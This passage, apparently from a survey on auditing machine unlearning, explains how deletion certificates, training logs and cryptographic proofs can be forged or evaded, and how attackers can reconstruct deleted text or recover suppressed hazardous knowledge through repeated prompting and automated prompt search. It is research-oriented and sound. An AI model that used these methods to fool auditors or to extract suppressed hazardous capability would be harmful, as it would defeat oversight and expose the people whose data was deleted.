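The retrained reference, which is correct by definition, passed all three parts of the test in only 1 of 45 cases. It nearly always passed the part on forgotten facts, but it stayed within the damage limit in 11 cases and met the relearning condition in 7. The original model, which had not forgotten anything, exceeded the damage limit in 41 cases. The fixed thresholds were too strict for these models, and Yang and Yeung could see that only because they had references to try them on.

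The certificate can also err in the other direction. The researchers built models that kept the unwanted facts in their weights but lowered the score of each forbidden answer by a fixed amount just before choosing a word. This is pure suppression, yet the models passed every output-based check in 12 of 45 cases. They argue that no finite list of questions can rule out such a trick, so they offer their test for methods that developers use in good faith, not for models built to evade it.

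Some versions of the test could not have excluded any candidate. One part of the test ranks the model's errors on forgotten facts against its errors on facts it never learned. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. To judge 20 candidates at once with a 5 per cent risk of error, the test needs a p-value of 1/400 or less. It therefore excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 never-learned facts, there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test excluded 498 candidates. Adding these facts takes almost no extra work, because the developer only has to run the model on them.

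The method also needs facts the model never learned, and these must be similar enough to the forgotten facts to show how a retrained model would handle those. The never-learned facts in TOFU are not similar enough, and the test rejected every candidate. Good matches might be equally hard to find for the woman's post, which mentions a rare illness and unusual drugs.

Even a developer who has a reference model can miss retained facts by comparing the two models only on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that candidates that looked close to the reference on those wordings still retained the facts when tested on paraphrases. Their loss on the paraphrases was 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, which makes the right answer about 17 times as probable.

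When Yang and Yeung reset the thresholds to match what retrained models achieve, and allowed for variation between retraining runs, they could certify a candidate in 15 of the 45 cases. Setting these thresholds requires retrained models, so a developer would have to do at least some of the retraining that the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

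## Deletion records, training logs and cryptographic proofs

If an auditor can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it has unlearned the woman's post, the auditor can ask for evidence of what the developer did. This evidence ranges from ordinary business records to cryptographic proofs that a computer carried out a particular calculation.

### What ordinary records can show

Suppose the developer keeps a provenance record of every document's web address and collection date. When the woman writes in, staff open a deletion ticket that lists her request, the documents they matched to it and the date they removed them. After each change to the dataset, a program calculates its hash, a short string that would change if a single letter of the data did. A register links each released model to the hash of the dataset it was trained on.

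An auditor with access to the files can recompute the hash, confirm that it matches the register, search the dataset for the post, and compare the old and new versions to see what else the developer removed. If the developer published the old hash before the woman complained, it can't later pass off a different file as the old dataset. The search may miss copies, though. For example, if a patients' forum quoted the post, most of the text could remain in the data after staff closed the ticket.

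The weak point is the link between the dataset and the weights. A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the training program read that file and no other. The developer could delete the post, update the hash and release the old model under a new version number, and the documents would all be consistent. The auditor has to trust the developer that the register entry is accurate and that no other copies of the data or the model exist.

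### Replaying the training log

A proof-of-learning log lets the auditor test that link. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021 so that developers could show they had done the work of training a model. Each training step uses a small batch of records. The developer saves the weights along the way and logs the batches and settings that led from one saved version to the next. The auditor loads one version, repeats the logged steps, and measures how far the result is from the next version. Computers round and add numbers slightly differently, so the auditor accepts any distance below a chosen tolerance.

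A thief who stole only the finished model would struggle to invent such a log. But a deletion audit checks the developer, who already has the complete log of the original training and needs to alter only the steps that used the post. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Suppose again that the model is a single number w, fitted by minimizing half the squared error. The slope of the loss on a batch is w minus the batch's mean, and a training step subtracts the learning rate times that slope from w. Let w be 4 and the learning rate 0.1. The developer trains on the batch {1, 9}, where 9 is the record that somebody later wants deleted. The mean is 5 and the slope is −1, so w moves to 4.1. The batch {4, 6} has the same mean and would also move w to 4.1, so the developer can write {4, 6} in the log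 instead. An auditor who replays the step will get exactly the saved weight, although the developer has not changed the model.

In a real network, the two batches would have to give the same slope for every weight, which rarely happens exactly. Large batches are more likely to match closely because they average out the differences between records. If the updates from single records have a total variance of σ², the updates from batches of b records have a variance of σ²/b, and the chance that a batch's update is at least ε away from the average is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and b = 10,000, at most 1 per cent of batches are 0.1 or more away, so at least 98 per cent of random pairs are within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that forging within any fixed tolerance becomes almost certain as batches grow, provided the developer can choose the batch size and collect as much similar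 data as it likes.

Their attack draws many candidate batches that leave out the deleted record and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original. They tested it on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the replayed weights were about 0.000001 away from the saved ones. When they drew every replacement from the same 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the distance stayed below 0.0001. A developer could thus use the replacement batches to claim that the other 59,000 images had been deleted.

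Training with the post and training without it can produce the same weights, so Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't tell from the final weights or the saved versions whether a developer unlearned. They treat unlearning as a property of a procedure, such as retraining from scratch on the remaining data, and hold that the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it ran the procedure. Certified unlearning also requires separate evidence that the developer used the certified algorithm.

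The argument shows that a plausible log is weak evidence unless the auditor can detect forgeries. The developer still either trained on {1, 9} or did not, and the forged log is a false account of what happened. An honest retraining run would also be unlikely to end at the old weights, because it would use randomly chosen batches.

### How hard forging is in practice

An auditor can detect a forged step if its error is larger than the noise from repeating a computation. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both the error and the noise on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. Repeating an honest step in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same kind of chip changed the weights by at most about 0.000001. Forging a step in which every record had to be removed produced errors at least 10,000 times larger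 than the noise, so an auditor who had measured the noise first would have caught every such forgery.

Forging is easier when only one record in a batch must be replaced, because the other records make the substitution harder to detect. The error then ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the noise. In the less precise BF16 format, replacing one record in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise. That case resembles a deletion request for a single blog post. A language model may also train on most documents only about once, so the developer would have very few steps to forge. However, Suliman and colleagues found that records the model predicted badly were harder to replace, and Kong and colleagues could not forge the removal of outliers. The woman's unusual post might therefore be one of the harder records to hide.

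Setting the tolerance is also difficult. An auditor with an RTX 4090 graphics chip might measure noise of 0.00000001 and use that as the limit. An honest developer who trained on a Tesla V100 could fail, because the difference between the chips alone can produce an error 100 times larger. Teodora Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, since the same seeds, software and hardware should give identical results. X's bit-for-bit replay of a language model shows that identical results are possible with careful preparation, but an outside auditor may not have the original hardware.

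Theory also suggests that forgeries may be detectable. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculate how much of the space of possible records could imitate a given record's training step to within a tolerance ε. Under certain smoothness assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the upper bound on the volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A random record would almost never work, so a forger would need unusual data that a statistical test might detect.

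The theorem applies to one step at a time and assumes that records are spread smoothly through a continuous space. That assumption suits photographs better than web text, where exact and near copies are common. A forger who has a second copy of the post can use it instead of a strange record.

### Planted backdoors and dishonest retraining

A data owner can also prepare a test before training, called backdoor verification, by adding a small pattern to some pictures and giving them a false label. A model trained on these pictures learns to output the false label whenever a picture contains the pattern. The owner later asks the provider to delete the pictures, then tests the model on new ones with the same pattern. If the model still outputs the false label, the owner has strong evidence that the provider kept the data. As with canaries, it is too late for the woman to do this.

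Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found a way for a dishonest provider to pass both a backdoor check and a log replay. The provider retrains without the deleted pictures, but it doesn't choose its batches at random. It starts with a batch drawn from the full dataset and replaces each deleted picture with the most similar remaining picture that has the same label. Because the log is accurate, every step replays with zero error, and no deleted picture appears in it, so even an auditor who tolerates no error will accept it.

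The backdoor check fails because of the false labels. If the owner marked a picture of a 3 and labelled it as an 8, the provider replaces it with a genuine 8, and the model never learns to connect the pattern with the label. On three image datasets, the owner had a 99.7 to 99.9 per cent chance of accepting the dishonest model as unlearned, almost the same as for honest retraining.

However, the provider gained little from this when the data were balanced. On the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures, the honest model scored 83.6 out of 100, and the dishonest one scored 82.4 or 83.8, depending on how the provider chose replacements. The dishonest model seems to have retained hardly any extra information about those pictures. When the deletions left some categories short of examples, the score on test pictures rose from 65.2 with honest retraining to 67.3 or 76.5 with dishonest retraining. The method also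 takes slightly longer than honest retraining, so it would not attract a provider that wants to save computation.

Zhang and colleagues offer such a provider a method that needs less computation, which alters the old log and makes small changes to the saved weights. The resulting model still classified all the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It passed a log replay with a tolerance of 0.001, but the backdoor check was almost certain to expose it. The tolerance was also generous, about 1,000 times the noise that Suliman and colleagues measured in 32-bit training. The experiments therefore show that passing both checks doesn't prove honest deletion, but not that a provider can pass both without the computation that retraining requires.

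### Proofs that a computation ran

Trusted hardware can produce evidence that an auditor can check without repeating the training. The unlearning code runs in an enclave, a protected part of the computer's memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to tamper with. The chip can issue a remote attestation, which *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes as a signed report that the expected unlearning code is running in a genuine enclave.

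Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, used Intel's SGX enclaves for SISA-style sharded training. Their system first proves that the original model learned a record, and later that the replacement model came from retraining the affected shard without it. Digests of the data and saved models let the enclave detect if the provider swaps a file stored outside it. The common version of SGX at the time gave programs about 94 megabytes of protected memory, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights needs about 2 gigabytes. Later chips allow much larger enclaves. The auditor must still trust the manufacturer and the chip's security, and Weng and colleagues do not cover some known attacks on enclaves.

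A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the data or weights without revealing them, and then proves that a stated calculation turns the committed inputs into the committed output. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the inputs or the output. Thorsten Eisenhofer and colleagues developed a system that applies this to deletion. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the system proves the original training, the unlearning, and the record's absence from the updated dataset. They tested it on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks, according to the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), which describes the heavy computation required as a serious obstacle for both cryptographic and hardware methods.

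Neither approach automatically prevents dishonest retraining. A provider that picks convenient batches can still prove that it trained on them. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the provider select batches with a verifiable random function, whose output the provider can't choose and the auditor can check. Each record also has a committed bit, and setting that bit to 0 removes the record from every training step without revealing which records, or how many, the provider deleted.

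Near copies remain a problem, because a random batch may contain a record that has the same effect as the deleted one. Wang and colleagues would have the provider prove how similar each record's update is to the deleted record's, and would flag close matches. Someone must then decide whether to delete each match. The provider should probably delete a copy of the woman's post, but a provider that retrained honestly would keep another patient's account of the same illness.

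Proving a whole training run is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

Proving a single edit to a finished model takes much less computation. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) considers a company whose customers adapt its model on their own devices. When the company wants something deleted, it publishes a list of the weights most closely tied to the forget set. Each device sets those weights to zero and adjusts the rest by a fixed formula to limit the damage. The device commits to its weights before and after the edit, then proves that it followed the formula without revealing the customer's private model to the company.

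Producing the proof for an image classifier took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes long. On OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, the same editing method recovered only about 70 per cent of the original accuracy. Maheri and colleagues state that forgetting itself "is not a cryptographic guarantee". The proof shows that the device applied the edit correctly, but only tests such as membership inference can show whether the edit worked. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that proving the prescribed update ran does not show how much rounding error it accumulated.

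The proof for the largest model in these studies, which has 13 billion weights, covers the model's behaviour but not its training. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on them. At 13 billion weights, proving the main operations for a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These timings are from tests of separate components, and the method uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers.

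An auditor could use this system to get a trustworthy figure for the model's loss on the woman's post. Normally, the developer can't tune the model to the test because it commits to the weights before it sees the texts. After a deletion request, however, the developer already knows which post the auditor will ask about, so the auditor would do better to write new paraphrases of it. The auditor would also need a comparison to interpret the figure, as with any membership test. None of these systems proves that a developer retrained a large language model without a particular record.

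### Deleting from one model and serving another

A provider can give a complete proof of retraining and still keep using the old model. Weng and colleagues describe a provider that makes a second model, deletes the record from that one, and keeps answering users with the first. Zhang and colleagues assume that the auditor can confirm which model is in use, and say that replaying logs would otherwise be pointless.

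A provider may use two models for legitimate reasons. In the filtering system of Tiwary and colleagues, for example, the original model still drafts the answers. When the filter rejects a draft, the system blocks that draft's content words and has the original model try again. The woman's post would still influence the text users read, even if every record of how the provider made the unlearned model were accurate.

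A provider can also disguise the answers that the auditor sees. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) altered a model's final responses but left its internal activations unchanged. Checks based on outputs accepted these disguised submissions about 97 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models, which rejected more than 99 per cent of them. But the auditor would still have to know that the activations came from the model the public uses.

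Anyone can check that an open-weight model is the one covered by the proof by downloading the file and comparing it with the proof's commitment. For a closed model, the provider would have to show that each answer came from the committed weights. Weng and colleagues run predictions inside the enclave and add an auditor to monitor them. Zero-knowledge systems can also prove that an individual answer came from those weights, but a proof that takes minutes is too slow to accompany every reply.

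Checking a random sample of answers would take less work. If the old model wrote 1 per cent of the answers and the provider couldn't predict which ones the auditor would pick, checking 300 answers would detect the old model about 95 per cent of the time. A provider that used the old model for one answer in a million would probably go undetected.

Maheri and colleagues require later predictions to come from the committed model but accept that an old copy may survive on the device. No proof about the new model can show that every copy of the old one is gone, so an auditor still has to rely on inspections or a sworn statement like Everalbum's.

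### Why a perfect record is silent about capability

Suppose the developer removes the virology paper, retrains from scratch, proves every step, and proves that every answer comes from the new model. The safety team would then know that the paper had no part in training, but not whether the model can help someone rebuild a virus, since the rest of the virology literature is still in the dataset.

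A developer that removed a thousand papers could prove that it left out every document on its list, but not that the list included everything from which a model could learn the subject. Liang and colleagues' method could certify a low score on hazardous questions, but only for the committed weights and the questions the auditor chose.

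## How evidence of deletion can reveal what was deleted

An auditor often needs both the old model and the new one to check a deletion. If the two models treat the woman's post differently, she has some evidence that the developer changed something that concerns her. But anyone who can compare the models can use the same difference to find out what she wanted removed.

### Picking out the deleted record

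*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) studies this risk as a game. An attacker sees two records from the training data, and a coin toss decides which one the developer deletes. The attacker queries the model before and after the deletion, then guesses which record was deleted. This attack is called deletion inference. The developer always retrains from scratch, so the deletion is exact.

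For each of the two records, the attacker subtracts the old model's loss from the new model's loss, then picks the record with the larger increase as the deleted one. The original training kept both losses low, but retraining leaves out the deleted record, so its loss tends to rise. On a set of 506 records of Boston house prices, this attack won 99.8 per cent of games against linear regression and 80.4 per cent against a small neural network. Guessing would win 50 per cent. Against neural networks on four classification tasks, the attack won between 54.2 and 92.9 per cent.

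If the loss counts wrong answers, the expected increase equals Feldman's memorization score. Deletion is therefore easiest to notice for the records the model has memorized most, and the woman's post is probably one of them.

In deletion reconstruction, the attacker must produce the deleted record without a list of candidates. Gao and colleagues tried this on a trigram model trained on 42,068 sentences. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. The attacker finds every three-word sequence whose probability fell after the deletion and joins the sequences where they overlap. This recovered 97.3 per cent of deleted sentences completely and in the right word order. A trigram model is an easy target because it is little more than a table of word counts, and each deletion changes only a few entries.

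### Why exact unlearning gives no protection

In the earlier example, the model is the mean of its training data. For 2, 4 and 9 it is 5, and after exact deletion of the 9 it is 3. An attacker who has both means and knows how many records there were can calculate 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9, although neither mean alone reveals the 9.

Exact unlearning guarantees only that the developer could have obtained the new model without the record. The old model still reflects the record, so an attacker who has both models can try to infer the record from the difference between them. A less thorough deletion might have made this harder. Certified unlearning has the same limitation, because its epsilon and delta compare the new model with a reference that never used the record and don't cover an attacker who also has the old model.

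Gao and colleagues show that differential privacy with strong parameters would prevent all their attacks, because it protects the old model too, but it usually lowers accuracy or requires more data. It would also remove the woman's evidence, since the old and new models would behave almost identically on her post whether or not the developer had deleted it.

### Extracting text from language models

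Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested exact unlearning on two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then went back to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned again without 10 per cent of the data. Their attacker knows the beginning of each deleted passage and tries to recover the rest. For each next word, the attacker computes

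log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the two models' probabilities for that word. If w is 1, q is just the old model's prediction. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. The attacker picks the word with the highest q, after excluding words that the old model considers very unlikely.

Suppose the old model gives the woman's real illness a probability of 0.2 and asthma 0.3, while the new model gives them 0.05 and 0.3. With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.8 for the real illness and 0.3 for asthma. The real illness is therefore more likely than asthma under q, although it is less likely under the old model alone.

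The table gives the percentage of deleted passages that the attacker recovered exactly. For the synthetic patient records, the attacker might know a name, a birth date or the date of a visit.

| Data | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news | Llama2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
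| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Patient records | not specified | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Retraining works well against an attacker who has only the new model. If the attacker also has information from the old model, most of the leak usually comes from there, and the deletion makes the leak worse. The attacker doesn't need the old weights. If the old model's interface displayed probabilities, an attacker who queried it and saved the results can use those. With an open-weight model, anyone could have kept a copy of the earlier version.

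Adding unrelated training data as a defence, even up to ten times the size of the forget set, reduced the attacker's success rate only slightly. Adding noise during retraining worked better, but enough noise to cancel the attacker's advantage left the model barely better on the retained data than it was before fine-tuning.

*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack that doesn't require the beginning of the text. It targets approximate unlearning and assumes that the attacker has the model's weights from before and after unlearning. A language model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and unlearning tends to change the rows of tokens that occur in the forget set. The attacker compares the rows in the two models to get a shortlist of tokens, then builds sentences from it one token at a time. At each step, the attacker keeps the sequences to which the old model assigns a high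 probability and the new model a much lower one.

With Llama2-7B and eight deleted texts at a time, the attack recovered 95 per cent of TOFU texts exactly after gradient ascent and 93.75 per cent after NPO. Ranking sentences from the same shortlist only by the old model's predictions recovered 28.75 per cent in both cases. With 128 deleted texts, the attack still recovered more than 70 per cent. An attacker who sees only the two models' output probabilities has to search the whole vocabulary. In one such test on news sentences with a smaller model, exact recovery fell from 76.25 to 55 per cent.

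Exact retraining made this attack much less effective, although it still recovered a few texts. This is compatible with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose attacker starts with part of the passage and so has less to search for. Retraining may therefore make reconstruction harder in practice, but its guarantee doesn't cover this.

In all these language-model experiments, the models trained several times on small datasets. More passes make texts much easier to recover. In the small-model test, the white-box version of *TRACE* recovered 51.25 per cent of texts after four passes and 83.75 per cent after six. A blog post that appeared once among billions of documents in a large model's training data would usually be much harder to recover, though an unusual post is at greater risk than most.

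Providers often keep old versions for audits or to undo an update, so engineers and auditors may have access to both the old and new models. A provider could show the woman the difference between them and then destroy the old one. That would protect her from later misuse of the provider's copy, but nobody could repeat the audit, and copies that other people had downloaded would remain.

### The same number as evidence and as a leak

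The audit score of Tiwary and colleagues measures how well deleted texts separate from retained ones on the gap

G = average over the words of a response of (log p_old − log p_new).

Because a text's loss is the average of −log p, this is exactly the loss increase that Gao and colleagues' attacker uses. Tiwary and colleagues rely on the fact that the provider has both models, while an outsider sees only the deployed model's answers.

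Tiwary and colleagues also try three other ways of comparing the two models' predictions and report the best of the four AUCs for each method, which inflates the results somewhat. Forgetting is the share of informative words in the correct answer that the model leaves out when asked about deleted authors. Retention is the share it includes when asked about retained authors. Both measures ignore words already in the question.

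To test resistance to membership inference, an attacker looks for refusals and repetition in the model's answers. The attacker uses these signs to try to distinguish questions about deleted authors from similar questions about invented authors who were never in the training data. A resistance score of 1 means the attack does no better than chance, and 0 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

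These are the scores when a Llama model with 3 billion weights unlearned 20 of TOFU's authors:

| Method | How it works | Forgetting | Retention | Resistance | Audit AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| GradDiff | Adds ordinary training on the retain set | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| WGA | Gradient ascent that eases off on words already made unlikely | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
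| SatImp | Gives some words more weight in the loss | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| NPO | Treats forgotten answers as rejected ones | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | NPO without the original model as a reference | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer "I don't know" | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | Distorts activations on the forget set | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
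| CEU | Suppresses the correct next word | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| UNDIAL | Retrains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PDU | Forgets within a limit on the damage to retained data | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tiwary and colleagues conclude that no method meets all four criteria. NPO, UNDIAL and PDU fail only on retention, and DPO fails only on resistance. RMU, the activation method that developers use mainly against hazardous knowledge, gives the provider a nearly perfect audit score but leaks membership. Its resistance of 0.40 corresponds to an attack AUC of about 0.80. With an 8-billion-weight model, RMU scored 0.97 on forgetting and 0.99 on retention, but still only 0.48 on resistance.

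The leak is easy to see in the answers of a model unlearned with RMU. When asked for other books by a deleted author, the model produced a garbled sentence containing the phrase "the correct version of who you are". If a chatbot answered sensibly about every patient except the woman, a stranger could guess that she had asked for a deletion and that the developer once had data about her.

The results for the eleven methods depend partly on how much the model has to unlearn. When the same 3-billion-weight model unlearned only two authors, SatImp scored 0.97 for forgetting, 0.86 for retention, 0.95 for resistance and 1.00 for auditability, which comes close to meeting all four criteria without any remedy.

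On MUSE, with a 7-billion-weight model, the average audit AUC was lower, at 0.85 for news and 0.81 for books. RMU's AUC was only 0.53 on books, where its retention score was zero. RMU had damaged answers about retained passages as badly as answers about deleted ones, so the gap no longer distinguished the two. A low audit score can therefore mean that a method changed the model too little or that it changed answers about retained and deleted passages alike.

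### Widening the gap and then hiding it

The remedy has two stages. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further with a penalty of max(0, 6 − G) on deleted texts, where G is the gap, and penalizes any gap on retained texts. At a gap of 6, the new model gives each word, on average, about 1/400 of the probability that the original gave it. On TOFU, the methods that needed this stage were mainly CEU, gradient ascent and SatImp. On MUSE, all eleven methods received it.

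GapWiden gives the provider better evidence but also makes the leak worse. Tiwary and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage as the distance between the attack's AUC and 0.5. With GapWiden, this advantage tripled for gradient ascent, from 0.10 to 0.30, and more than doubled for CEU, from 0.11 to 0.26.

The second stage, GapVeil, is meant to hide the gap from users. This filter rejects the original model's drafts when their gap is too large and allows up to three new drafts. If every draft fails, the system sends the one with the smallest gap, so a user can still receive an answer that the filter rejected.

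Averaged over the eleven methods, the results changed as follows:

| Test | Forgetting | Retention | Resistance | Audit AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors, 3-billion-weight model | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 1.00 |
| MUSE news | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.99 |
| MUSE books | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.99 |

Retention fell sharply on MUSE news. Tiwary and colleagues think the filter rejects correct answers because the deleted and retained articles share people, phrases and themes. A filter for the woman's post might also block answers about other patients with her illness.

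The resistance scores are also too generous, because an attack AUC below 0.5 counts as perfect resistance even though an attacker could reverse the ranking. When Tiwary and colleagues measured the distance from 0.5 in either direction, the attacker's advantage after GapVeil was between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. This was clearly better for RMU, which started at 0.23, but not for gradient ascent, which started at 0.10. The attacker sees only the text of the answers, so these results don't show how well the system would resist a stronger attack such as LiRA.

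### Whether this counts as deletion

After the remedy, the provider uses the unlearned model only as a detector to check the original model's drafts, never to answer users. The provider has deleted nothing from the model in service, by any definition of removal based on weights.

The provider could still cite the EDPB's draft guidelines, which accept output filters for now in some cases. But that would only defend suppression, and the provider would have to tell the woman that it is suppressing her post. A high audit AUC shows that the provider has built a detector that recognises her post. The provider also can't retire the original model while the service depends on it, so a temporary filter could become permanent.

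The filter may also replace her data with something false. Before unlearning, the model correctly described one of TOFU's invented authors, the geologist Hina Ameen, as a faculty member at the University of Karachi. With the filter on, one version of the system described her as having no tie to any educational institution, and another described her as holding a post at a different institute. A retrained model might produce false details too, but the woman could reasonably object to a system that replaces her real diagnosis with a made-up one.

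If the original weights leaked, whoever obtained them would have the model as it was before her request, without the filter. If only the widened model leaked, its unusually low probabilities for her post could reveal that she had asked for a deletion. Someone with both models could compute the gap between them and search for text that makes it large, as in *TRACE*. The provider would have made this search easier by deliberately widening the gap. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that access to either set of weights could in theory expose the deleted data. They assume both stay secret, and warn that using the method on open-weight models would carry "severe privacy risks".

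## Adversarial tests for remaining hazardous capability

Suppose a safety team claims to have unlearned virology from its model. An evaluator tests the claim by trying to recover the knowledge, as an attacker would. One successful attack refutes the claim, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence for it, because a different attack might have worked. Evaluators therefore try several kinds of attack, which require increasing levels of access to the model.

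*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. A gray-box attacker also knows some facts about the model, such as its architecture or the unlearning procedure the developer used. A white-box attacker has the weights. Most published evaluations of unlearning assume a black-box attacker, which Shankar and colleagues think understates the threat in most real deployments.

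### How to read a WMDP score

Evaluators usually report an attack's effect as a change in accuracy on WMDP. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses WMDP's 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so even a model that would refuse to reply gets a score.

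If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those right, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. Łucki and colleagues tested the open model Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4 per cent in biology, so k was about 53 per cent. After unlearning with RMU it scored 29.9 per cent, so k was about 7 per cent. The test had 1,273 questions, and on a test that long luck rarely moves a guesser's score more than 2.4 points from 25 per cent, so the model probably retained a little knowledge. On a test of 157 questions, luck could move the score by nearly 7 points, enough to explain a result of 29.9 per cent.

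A model can retain knowledge despite a low test score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the same score, 24.67 per cent, for several models unlearned in different ways. These models probably chose the same letter every time, and if so, the score doesn't show what their weights contain. A score far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing is also suspicious, because a model can't reliably avoid the right answers without some information about them.

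Li and colleagues warn that a high score can also exaggerate the danger. General knowledge can rule out some wrong options. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 40.8 per cent for a model whose developers had filtered hazardous documents out of its training data. Choosing the right option is also easier than giving useful help. When Łucki and colleagues used special prompts to raise an RMU model's score, its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The score is still a reasonable proxy, because Li and colleagues found that models with lower WMDP scores were less capable of assisting misuse.

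### Asking again

The simplest test is to ask the question differently. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750 per cent. An increase of that size multiplies a score by 18.5, so the starting score can't have been above 5.4 per cent. If the questions had four options, guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. The size of the increase therefore partly reflects a poor starting measurement.

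Pan and Wang tested what happens when a user persists. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, unlearned the WMDP biology material, and asked each question twice. In one version, whenever the first answer was wrong, the tester told the model so and barred it from repeating that answer. A guesser would then choose among three options and reach 25 + 75/3 = 50 per cent overall. In another version, the tester asked the model to reconsider without hinting whether it was right, so a guesser would stay at 25 per cent. The Llama models scored as follows:

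| Model | First answer | Second answer, wrong option barred | Second answer, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Judging by the models' first answers, gradient ascent and NPO seemed to have removed the knowledge, but it was clearly still there. The last column is the cleanest evidence, because the tester supplied no information about the answer.

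RMU did much better, but Pan and Wang suspect that it made the model rigid instead of erasing the knowledge. In a further version of the test, the tester said that the first answer was wrong but left all four options open. The original model changed its answer in 99.8 per cent of cases and the RMU model in 17.6 per cent.

They also placed a conversation before the test question. After a series of multiple-choice questions on sociology, the NPO model's biology score rose from 25.3 to 31.8 per cent. The sociology questions can't have taught the model virology, so the conversation must have weakened the suppression. With RMU, a conversation about the hazardous material reduced the model's score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, from 55.2 to 23.0 per cent. A student who asked such a model about viruses might then get nonsensical answers to questions about history.

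These tests are weak evidence about gradient ascent and NPO, because both methods damaged nearly all of the model's abilities. Before any conversation, the two unlearned models scored only 24.8 and 27.7 per cent on MMLU, compared with 57.4 for the original, and no developer would release a model in that state. Some of the recovery may simply be the models starting to answer multiple-choice questions again.

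A model that passes this kind of test can resist users who simply keep trying. That matters for a closed model with millions of users, most of whom won't attempt anything more elaborate.

### Automated prompt search

A determined attacker can automate the search for prompts that recover a hidden answer. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes variations on a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a scoring step measures how close each answer comes to the hidden one. The next round starts from the highest-scoring variations, and the process continues for up to 4,220 prompts per question in total. The attack succeeds on a question if any of these prompts produces the hidden answer.

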